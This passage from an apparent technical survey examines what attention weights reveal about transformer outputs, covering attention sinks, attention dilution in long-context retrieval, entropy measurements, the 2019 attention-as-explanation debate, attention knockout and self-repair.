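In the first four models, visual sinks receive 0.29 to 0.77 of the in-image attention but contribute only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output vector's length. This comparison overstates the difference because the attention figures exclude the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink receives about 74 per cent of the question's attention. If it receives a similar share in the layer with the strongest visual sinks, those sinks receive less than a fifth of the total attention, although they receive 70 per cent of the in-image attention. The difference is still real, since the visual sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token. The last column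 shows that the text sink contributes heavily to the output.

Zhang and colleagues also edited the keys of the visual sinks so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. In the same four models, the text sink gained weight, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the object in question gained no attention. But the most heavily weighted image token, which had never been on the object before the edit, was now on it in 16 to 72 per cent of images. When a program used Qwen3-VL-8B's attention map to choose a region to enlarge, it missed the object in 78 per cent of cases before the edit and 10 per cent after it.

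Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, and in these layers the question's tokens are too far from the start of the prompt to attend to the text sink. A few image tokens receive most of the in-image attention instead. These tokens have values of ordinary size and dominate the output. (A relative length above 1 means that other contributions partly cancel theirs.) In Gemma-4-E2B, removing their contributions leaves an output almost unrelated in direction to the original (cosine 0.02). Attention maps with the same bright spots can therefore come from models in which those spots have opposite roles.

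### What recordings leave open

Recording the values as well as the attention weights is enough to distinguish Gemma-4 from the other models. But contribution weights describe the output of a head or layer, which later layers may amplify or cancel. A recording also cannot show whether the attention weights were necessary, because different weights can produce the same output.

Recording which heads copy text from the context can't show how the model would compensate for losing them. Wu and colleagues found that when they switched off only the strongest retrieval heads, the remaining ones still recovered parts of the planted statement. An analyst who had recorded the strongest heads copying every word might have concluded that the model would retrieve nothing without them.

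The same uncertainty applies to context items. Suppose an auditor records a retrieval head while a model answers "Tuesday", and finds 90 per cent of the head's attention weight on copy A and a contribution weight of nearly 1. The auditor can report that this head read copy A at that step. The auditor would have to run the model on the context without copy A to find out whether the head would then have attended to copy B.

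## Measurements of attention as the context grows

Researchers have to measure how far a trained model's attention spreads as the context grows, because the dispersion theorem does not specify how the model's scores change with context length. The most detailed measurements come from a small model that searches its context of up to a million tokens.

### Searching through 10,000 documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues built this model, BlockSearch, for *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to find documents. The context holds a collection of documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a question. The model must write the code of the document that best answers the question. Tokens in a document attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, while the question's tokens attend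 to the whole collection. They trained the model on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000, the largest of which contained about a million tokens.

On questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches and passages, BlockSearch wrote the right code for 95.8 per cent of questions when given 500 documents and 0.2 per cent when given 10,000. To find out what changed, Gollapudi and colleagues examined layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of the code. Attention output is a sum over tokens, so they could split it exactly into a part from the right document and a part from everything else. The table gives the median length of each part over 100 questions.

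| Documents | Right codes | Part from the right document | Part from the rest | Whole output | Right document's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 43.0 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 31.0 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 7.6 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 2.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 0.01 |

The share in the last column is the length of the right document's part divided by the length of the whole output. (The two parts point in different directions, so their lengths don't add up to the length of the whole.) The share fell from 0.91 to 0.01 while the output shrank by only 36 per cent, so monitoring the output's size alone would have given little sign of trouble.

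As the context grew, text from the wrong documents contributed more to the output. The length of its contribution relative to the output rose from 0.28 to 0.87, while that of the token that opens every document, which acts as an attention sink in many heads, rose only from 0.21 to 0.35. The outputs for different questions also became more alike, and their median cosine similarity rose from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000. The model still gave 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it was choosing wrong documents rather than repeating a default answer.

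A second model, trained the same way from SmolLM2-360M, showed the same pattern. The right document's share of its output fell from 0.64 to less than 0.01.

### Heads that still rank the right document first

Some heads continued to pick out the right document after the model had stopped naming it. Gollapudi and colleagues gave each document a score in each head, equal to the score of its best token before the softmax. With 500 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98 per cent of questions. This fell to 51 per cent with 2,500 documents, 33 per cent with 5,000 and 8 per cent with 10,000. At 5,000 documents, the model wrote the right code for only 18.8 per cent of questions. (One row of the paper's main results table puts the head figure near 100 per cent at every size, which contradicts this analysis.)

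The gap arises partly because the layers above receive a weighted average rather than a ranking. A head can give the right item the largest weight and still pass on almost nothing from it, as in the earlier example with a million items.

The heads' rankings also diverge as the number of documents grows. When the researchers added up the scores from all 16 heads, the right document came first for 98 per cent of questions with 500 documents, but for only 6 per cent with 5,000. With 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for 33 per cent of questions. Random rankings would do so for about 0.3 per cent, so the scores still contain information about which document is right. But the researchers could identify the successful heads only because they knew the right answer, and an auditor who sees the heads rank several different documents first can't tell which ranking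 is correct.

### Why the right document lost weight

In the six heads of layer 19 that carry most of the retrieval signal, the right document's median share of the attention weight fell from 82 per cent to 0.18 per cent as the collection grew to 20 times its original size. The log-odds of this share fell by 7.94. Under the log-odds formula, the larger collection accounts for ln 20, or 3.00, of that drop, and the other 4.94 came from a narrower gap between the right document's scores and the rest. With the original gap, the right document would have kept about 19 per cent of the weight. The larger number of documents therefore directly explains less than half of the drop in log-odds in this layer, although the study's term for the whole problem is attention dilution.

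How the researchers built the collections probably explains some of the narrowing. For each of 400 questions, they took the right document and 24 similar but wrong ones, 10,000 in all. The smaller collections contain all 400 right documents plus a random selection of the wrong ones. In a collection of 500, each right document therefore competes with an average of only 0.25 of its 24 similar documents, while in the collection of 10,000 it competes with all 24. The number of close competitors grows almost a hundredfold while the collection grows twentyfold.

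However, the right document's own highest score also fell, from 25.3 to 13.9. The document's keys barely change with the size of the collection, because each document attends only to itself. The query must therefore have changed, and the collection can affect the query only through attention in lower layers. Dilution in those layers may have weakened the search in layer 19, but the study doesn't trace this.

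Comparing BlockSearch with dense retrieval helps show whether its accuracy falls because the test is hard or because of a problem with attention. A dense retriever converts the question and each document into one vector and picks the closest document, so the documents never share a softmax when it searches. Gollapudi and colleagues trained one from the same base model on the same data. On MS MARCO, its accuracy also fell, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent, which suggests that much of BlockSearch's decline there came from harder collections. On HotpotQA, whose questions each have two right documents, the dense retriever still scored 79.5 per cent with 10,000 documents while BlockSearch scored 0.5, which is much stronger evidence of a problem with attention.

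The researchers also tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, without extra training. Its accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent. They present this as the same degradation, but the drop is close to the dense retriever's, and outside researchers can't record the model's attention to check whether it is.

### Trials of three remedies

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes to the attention calculation. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 documents.

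| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, unchanged | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With an added sink | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| With log *n* scaling | 16.5% | 56.8% |
| With document selection | 18.8% | 78.5% |
| With scaling and selection | 20.5% | 72.5% |
| Dense retriever | 20.2% | 79.5% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the versions with scaling, such as 17.8 instead of 16.5.)

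The added sink is a learned constant like the one in GPT-OSS. It lowers all the weights in a head by the same proportion, so the ratio between the weights on the right document and the wrong ones doesn't change, which may be why the sink barely helped. It was on during training and off for the tests, but switching it back on made almost no difference.

Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents did much better, even though the right document still received only 1.9 per cent of the weight in the retrieval heads, 11 times its share without scaling. The 1.9 per cent is a median, and the model got most MS MARCO questions wrong at this size, so it describes a typical failure. The right document's share may have been much higher on questions that the model answered correctly.

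To select documents, the model adds up the heads' scores for each document at layer 16 and keeps only the 256 highest-scoring documents for the layers above. The right document was among these 256 for 96 per cent of the MS MARCO questions, even with 10,000 documents, so the layer 16 scores still contained useful information about which document was relevant. The near-complete recovery on HotpotQA suggests that competition from the other 9,744 documents had caused most of the failure there.

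Selection also gives an auditor a short list of candidates, because above layer 16 the answer can draw directly on only 256 documents. The excluded documents may still have affected the answer indirectly, because the question's tokens attended to them in the lower layers.

The remedies only delay the decline. On LIMIT, a test in which questions match short biographies by exact words, the score of the version with both scaling and selection fell from 50 per cent with 46 biographies to 13.5 per cent with 10,000. The dense retriever scored 2.9 per cent at that size.

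### Entropy in different attention designs

Entropy describes how a head spreads its weight over the whole context, whereas the split of BlockSearch's output follows a single document. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (November 2026) compared the entropy of several attention designs as the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Their models had 345 million parameters and were trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens.

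Two of the designs select blocks of text up to a fixed limit. HiLS attends to at most 32 blocks of 63 tokens each, plus the last 512 tokens. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) selects about 2,000 tokens and combines them with recent text and with summaries of earlier blocks. DashAttention, the entmax design described earlier, can select more blocks as the context grows, while full attention covers the whole context. All the models in this comparison used the same position encoding.

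The researchers measured the same final tokens at every length and only added earlier text, so differences in the text being predicted can't explain the results. For each token, head and layer, they calculated the entropy $H$ at length $L$ and at 8K, and then averaged the absolute differences:

$$\text{drift}(L) = \text{mean of } \big|H(L) - H(8\text{K})\big|$$

| Design | Entropy drift, 8K to 64K | Planted item found at 8K | At 32K | At 128K |
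|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.64 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Full attention with log scaling | 1.31 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| DashAttention | 1.38 | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| NSA | 0.31 | 89% | 25% | 9% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the effective number of attended tokens grows in proportion to the context, an eightfold increase in length adds ln 8, or 2.08, to the entropy. When the context grew eightfold, the average entropy of full attention rose by more than this, from 4.44 to 7.07, so the effective number of tokens grew nearly fourteenfold, from about 85 to about 1,180.

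The effective number of tokens grows faster than the context when a head's concentrated attention spreads out, as in the earlier example with a constant score gap of 8. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens to remove the growth that comes from length alone. With full attention, this normalized entropy still rises from 0.49 to 0.64. Even if it stayed constant, the effective number of tokens would grow with the context, as the square root of the length if the value were 0.5.

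The drift figures for the other designs are mean absolute changes, so they can't be read directly as growth factors. If one head's entropy rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, the drift is 1 but the average entropy hasn't changed. For full attention, the drift (2.64) almost equals the rise in the average (2.63), so nearly all the changes were increases. For NSA, a drift of 0.31 could mean that every head's effective number rose by about a third, every head's fell by about a quarter, or some rose and others fell. The figures also don't measure quite the same thing in each design. For NSA, the researchers had to spread the weight on each block summary over the tokens in that block before calculating entropy.

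A fixed budget doesn't guarantee steady entropy. With rotary position encoding, HiLS had an entropy drift of 2.37 at a context length of 16K and 1.67 at 32K, and it found none of the planted items at either length.

### Steady entropy on the wrong items

NSA's entropy barely changed, so its attention was about as concentrated as before, but it was often on blocks without the answer. Hu and colleagues checked how the selection rule ranked the block that contained the planted item. NSA ranked that block first in at least one layer for 29 per cent of questions at 8K and 10 per cent at 64K. The share of questions with the block among the top eight fell from 84 to 34 per cent. HiLS ranked it first for 97 per cent of questions at 8K and 98 per cent at 64K.

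Full attention with log scaling drifted more than four times as much as NSA but found the planted item far more often. At 64K, the scaling raised the attention scores by only 21 per cent, but this was enough to raise accuracy from 1 to 100 per cent, which is good evidence that dispersion had caused the failure in this model. On a harder task with several similar items, accuracy rose from 0 to 83 per cent at 64K but reached only 48 per cent at 128K.

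Entropy also failed to explain differences in scores between models with nearly the same design. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how they divided their attention parameters among heads. The models with head widths of 256 and 512 had similar average entropy at 32K and 64K tokens, but the model with the wider heads scored about six points higher on a set of long-context tests. Scores varied by a similar amount between training runs, though three models with 3 billion parameters showed the same advantage for the widest heads.

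### Growth from head to head in larger models

BlockSearch and the 345-million-parameter models ran on contexts far longer than those they were trained on. Models trained on long contexts may behave differently. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that training on longer sequences lowered attention entropy at every test length. Training can therefore offset some of the dispersion, which is consistent with the discussion of score gaps.

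Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, measured attention in larger models, including GPT-OSS and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at context lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. In each head, they counted the tokens whose attention weight was at least a tenth of the head's largest weight. This count grew more slowly than the context in at least 96 per cent of the heads they could assess. Heads with a sink or another strong peak typically had one to seven such tokens. In Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which have many heads with broader attention, the typical count was 12 to 19 at the longest contexts.

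The few large weights counted here may add up to only a small part of the total. Yang and Li illustrate this with scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The number of clearly large weights then grows only as the logarithm of the length, but it takes about 61 per cent of a head's tokens to cover 90 per cent of its weight. In the real models, they used 4K contexts to predict how many tokens would cover a fixed share of the weight at 128K, and the predictions were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that measurements on short contexts hold for long ones.

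Coverage also differs widely between heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found one retrieval head that needed 21 tokens to cover 90 per cent of its weight in a context of 64,000 tokens, and another that needed 24,621. The counts grew with the context, but the three heads in the comparison kept their order from 32K to 128K. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) found that the pattern of how far back each head attends stayed largely the same from 4K to 100K. A head's breadth relative to other heads therefore seems fairly stable as the context grows, although Xu and colleagues found that it can vary with the text. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) found that, with 4,000 tokens of context, deeper layers needed the fewest tokens to cover 75 per cent of the weight, while the first layer spread its weight more widely.

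Another way to measure the effective number is to count the tokens a model needs to predict text well. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept only the tokens with the largest weights in every head and found the smallest number that raised the prediction loss by no more than 5 per cent. They tested nine models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. As the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the number needed rose, but its share of the context fell.

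More text can contain more useful information, so this growth doesn't have to come from competition. The researchers therefore ran a second test that kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background. The fact's tokens moved down the ranking and lost weight. Oddly, each background token had become less likely to outrank the fact, but there were more of them. If $K$ tokens are useful, $L$ is the context length and $p$ is the chance that a competitor outranks the weakest useful token, the expected number of tokens to keep is

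$$K + (L-K)\,p$$

Suppose a context of 1,000 tokens contains 5 useful ones, and each other token has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above them. The head then has to keep about 55 tokens to include all the useful ones. If the context grows to 4,000 tokens with the same 5 useful ones, and the chance falls to 2 per cent, the head has to keep about 85, even though each comparison is more reliable.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 after deleting tokens. Suppose that 100 tokens have equal weights and identical values. Without rescaling, the head needs 95 of them to keep its output within 5 per cent of the original, but with rescaling it needs only one. In the experiments, rescaling often greatly reduced the number of tokens needed. Part of the measured growth therefore comes from the need to preserve the total weight, and is not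 evidence that the model uses more pieces of information.

### How the first token hides the growth

Attention sinks can make a head's attention seem much steadier than it is. Suppose the first token always gets 70 per cent of the weight and the head spreads the other 30 per cent evenly over the rest of the context. When the rest grows from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the effective number of tokens, excluding the first, grows eightfold. If the first token is included, the effective number rises only from 27 to 51 when computed from entropy, and stays at 2.0 when computed from squared weights.

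Counts of large weights have the same weakness. The largest weight in that head is 70 per cent, so if the count includes only weights at least a tenth as large, a token needs at least 7 per cent to be counted. At most four other tokens can reach that threshold with the remaining 30 per cent, so the count cannot exceed five, however long the context is. This probably explains some of the small counts in heads with sinks.

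Sinks also distort measurements of what kind of text a model attends to. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracked the 1,000 most common token types in several models. These tokens made up about two thirds of the text but received 18 to 42 per cent of the attention. Almost all of the shortfall came from weight on the first token. With that weight excluded, the common tokens' share of attention was slightly larger than their share of the text.

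In BlockSearch, every document opens with the same token, so attention sinks occur throughout the collection. Six heads in layer 19 attend mainly to these tokens and give each document an equal share of weight, whatever the question. Gollapudi and colleagues excluded those heads when they measured the correct document's share of attention, because including them would have hidden most of the collapse.

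### Claims about one item in a long context

Whether an auditor can say that a head used one particular item depends first on how widely the head spreads its weight. The retrieval head that places 90 per cent of its weight on 21 tokens could be attending mainly to a single sentence, provided that the tokens are close together and don't include a sink. A claim about one sentence would make little sense for the head that needs 24,621 tokens to reach 90 per cent. If the weight is even over those tokens, a document of 500 tokens receives less than 2 per cent of the head's total weight. Some weight also goes to function words, which could hardly be the source of anything. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that, excluding the sink, 17.3 per cent of the weight across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B went to function words at least 65 tokens back.

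The model's design also matters. With full attention beyond the trained length, the effective number can grow faster than the context, and a claim that was reasonable at 8K tokens may be wrong at 64K. HiLS and NSA limit how many tokens a head can select, which makes it easier to list what the head attended to. But as NSA shows, the list may not contain the passage that answers the question.

In a long context, the split that Gollapudi and colleagues used is more informative than the ranking or the effective number. With 10,000 documents, the right document typically supplies about 1 per cent of the layer's output, yet an auditor who found a head that ranks it first could conclude that the model had used it. An auditor couldn't use the split to blame a particular wrong document, because the researchers measured all the wrong documents together. To find out whether one of them dominated, the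 auditor would have to calculate each document's contribution separately.

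## Experiments that alter attention weights

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on a head's attention weights by changing the weights while keeping the text the same. Three 2019 papers did this and reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's output. They mostly studied small recurrent classifiers, which read a text in order and assign it a label, such as "positive review". An encoder turned each word into a vector, an attention layer averaged the vectors, and a final layer produced the label.

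### Shuffled weights and a film review

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They tested both expectations on ten datasets, including film reviews, news stories and hospital discharge summaries.

One reviewer called a film a "waste of time", and a model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Judging by the attention weights, "waste" was largely responsible. Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and randomly reassigned the weights to the words 100 times, recalculating the output each time. The output changed by a median of 0.006.

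They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. For many texts, they found weights close to that maximum. In the film review, the new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.

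Attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their average correlation with leave-one-out effects was between 0.05 and 0.44. Correlations with gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change in each word, were similar. They were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in models whose encoder processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the weak agreement, because it mixes information from other words into each vector before the attention layer.

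Diabetes diagnoses were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

The figure of 0.006 understates the change, because probabilities near 0 or 1 move little even when the underlying score moves a lot. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.016 is an increase of 60 per cent. The Tuesday head's answer is an even coarser measure of change. One fifth of the ways to assign its five weights to its five items give 0.60 to the Monday note, and only these change the answer. The others produce outputs from 0.40 to 2.76, but the answer is always "Tuesday".

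### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. For a single head, zeroing and rescaling the weights in this way is the same calculation as the removal formula.

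In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision for only 9 to 14 per cent of documents. In 1 to 3 per cent, removing a random other sentence changed the decision but removing the top one did not. The top sentence therefore mattered more than a random one but was seldom necessary for the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contained enough evidence for the decision, as the two copies do in the Tuesday example. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", a stronger claim than these figures support.

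Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, and compared this order with one based on gradients. If the weights identified the most important items, the attention order should have needed the fewest removals. But in all 16 models with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Many of the recurrent models kept their decision until most of the items were removed. Models without an encoder changed their decision much sooner, and for these models the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

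### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, which made it easy to find some that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They had not shown that any trained model produces those weights.

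Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention by retraining each model with equal weights on every word. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they argued that those datasets couldn't settle whether attention weights explain a model's outputs. They also retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally varied. The variation was large for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights found for those patients less surprising.

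They then trained a complete adversarial model for each dataset, rewarding it for predictions close to those of the original model and attention weights far from the original ones. This was possible, but harder than finding new weights one text at a time. The attention weights diverged from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, while the predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average and were about as accurate as the original model's.

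Finally, they used the weights from both models to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Original model | Retrained with equal weights | Simple classifier, original weights | Simple classifier, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
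| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

In three of the four tasks, the adversarial weights were much less useful to the simple classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the original weights contained information about which words mattered for the task.

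They also argued that the dispute depended on the meaning of "explanation". A plausible explanation gives people a convincing reason for a prediction, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached it. A prediction can have several plausible explanations, so finding a second does not refute the first. But they accepted that if an explanation has to be faithful, it is a problem that very different weights can produce the same output.

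### Which arguments hold up

Jain and Wallace had not found a second model, so the objection about detached weights is correct on this point. But to learn whether an output depends on certain weights, an experimenter must be able to set them to values the model would not have produced. The output for the film review barely depended on which words had the weight, and the source of the alternative weights does not change that.

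The adversarial models show that a model's predictions don't determine its attention weights. They don't show that the original weights misrepresent which words the original model uses, because each adversarial model has its own parameters, and one that attends to different words may also use different words.

The simple classifier is good evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but it measures whether the weights are useful across a dataset. A word can be a useful clue in general without having affected a particular prediction. The same limit applies to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), which grouped the vectors by attention rank and measured how much information each group contained about the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and the type of attention used in most of the 2019 tests,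 higher ranks generally contained more information, even after adversarial training. When weights were nearly equal, their order was unreliable.

Serrano and Smith's result is the most useful for an auditor, because they tested the effects of particular items. An item with a large weight is more likely to matter, but the weight doesn't prove that it does. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is no use to an auditor, who needs to find out what influenced the output.

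### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

In most of the 2019 classifiers, every word had to pass through a single attention layer to reach the output. A transformer has many other routes. Mistral-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, and the residual stream carries information past each of them. Finding that a change to one head's weights has no effect is therefore much weaker evidence in a transformer than in those classifiers.

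The problem of mixed vectors also applies to language models, as does the mathematical result that different weights can give the same output. Counting changed decisions is less suitable for language models. Serrano and Smith used at most ten labels, and warned that with a much larger set of outputs almost any change might alter the top choice.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the dispute to models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, to test whether more attention to these tokens would help a model use earlier text. A constant of 2 raised the tokens' average weight by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with one billion parameters. In OPT-1.3B, gains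 at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. Predictions got worse in a LLaMA model with three billion parameters, but that result comes from only two runs.

This is weaker evidence against attention than Dangal and Shakya suggest. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. In a head where these tokens hold a third of the weight, each should then have 2.4 times its old weight rather than 1.2 times. Either the tokens already held most of the weight or the change had less effect than intended. Dangal and Shakya also checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, although most of the distances they tested were longer.

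The paper also argues that the fall in attention with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 58.5 per cent for the smaller LLaMA. The paper presents this as the opposite of what attention would predict, but attention fell more steeply in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less did better, as one would expect. The stronger evidence is that both models retrieved more facts as the distance grew, even though their attention fell, but this is also uncertain because the spacing between the facts changed too.

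*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a word with cases where it used the word anyway. When the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, the average attention weight on the word's mention in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. An auditor could not have used these averages to tell obedience from failure, though the averages could hide differences between heads.

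*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies the equal-weight test to a trained transformer, replacing the weights of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with equal weights while the model runs. This tests whether the trained model relies on its attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their models for the 2019 baseline, so they tested whether a model could learn the task without attention.

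### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen links between positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. The text stays the same, and a token whose link is blocked can still send information to other positions.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models recall facts. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (six billion), all of which the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They blocked the final position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the rest of the prompt. The block covered every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five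 in GPT-J, and they moved this window through the model.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject. The experiment shows that the subject tokens influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that they support it. The prompt doesn't say who owns Beats Music, so the model must have learned that in training.

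Geva and colleagues used windows of layers because information can get around a link blocked in only one layer. If attention has already copied information about the subject to the final position in layer 10, blocking the link in layer 20 doesn't remove it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of blocking access to a phrase that triggers a switch of language depended on the layer, and that layers 0 and 17 were critical. Once attention had written the trigger's information into the residual stream, that information could travel on without further attention to the trigger.

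Even if an experimenter blocks attention from the answer to a document in every layer, the document's content can still reach the answer through later tokens that attended to the document. To cut off the document completely, the experimenter has to block every later position from attending to it.

When knockout blocks a link, the softmax redistributes its weight over the remaining links, so the change in the answer may come from those, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. That study therefore also blocked links to the same item from an identity not associated with it, and used 100 repeats to estimate what changes to expect by chance. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between options in a prompt, blocks other kinds of link in the same layers as a control. Such controls are most convincing when the links they block had weights similar to those of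 the links being tested.

The measured size of an effect also depends on the formula. *Map the Flow* (2025), which applies knockout to models that answer questions about videos, reports the percentage change in the answer's probability. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the percentage change in the answer's average log-probability. If a knockout halves the probability of a one-token answer, the first measure always gives −50 per cent. The second gives −658 per cent if the probability started at 0.9 and −18 per cent if it started at 0.02. The 2026 study warns that its measure gives larger figures for more confident models, so it is unsuitable for ranking models by how much they depend on a document.

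### Why a blocked link may change nothing

Later parts of a model can make up for the loss of an earlier part, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in a seven-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the original answer.

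When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. They therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

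Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they removed single heads, on general text and in several families of models. If removing a head that adds 0.5 to the right token's score lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

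Part of the effect, possibly 30 per cent, came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the final scores are computed. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, including 0.5 from one head. Removing that head would lower the score to 14.5, but it would also make the residual stream slightly shorter, so normalisation might enlarge everything by 2 per cent and bring the score to 14.79. The score would then fall by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output had changed.

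Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that much of what looks like repair is already happening in the intact model. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They weakened this signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then start to respond. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal, and their opposition shrank as the signal did.

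A small effect from removing a component can have different explanations. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts 40 per cent of that. Removing the first component lowers the score by 1.2, which is the pair's net contribution. Suppose instead that nothing is subtracted, but a backup adds 0.8 only when the first component is removed. The score again falls by 1.2, although the component had contributed 2.0. A single removal can't distinguish these cases, but a series of partial changes can.

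Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, and mostly altered neurons rather than attention links. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response in their main experiment to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two studies used different tasks and altered different components, so both figures may be right.

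A model may have used a link even if blocking it didn't change the answer. The information may have arrived by another route, a backup may have made up for the blocked link, or another item may contain the same information, as copy B does in the Tuesday example.

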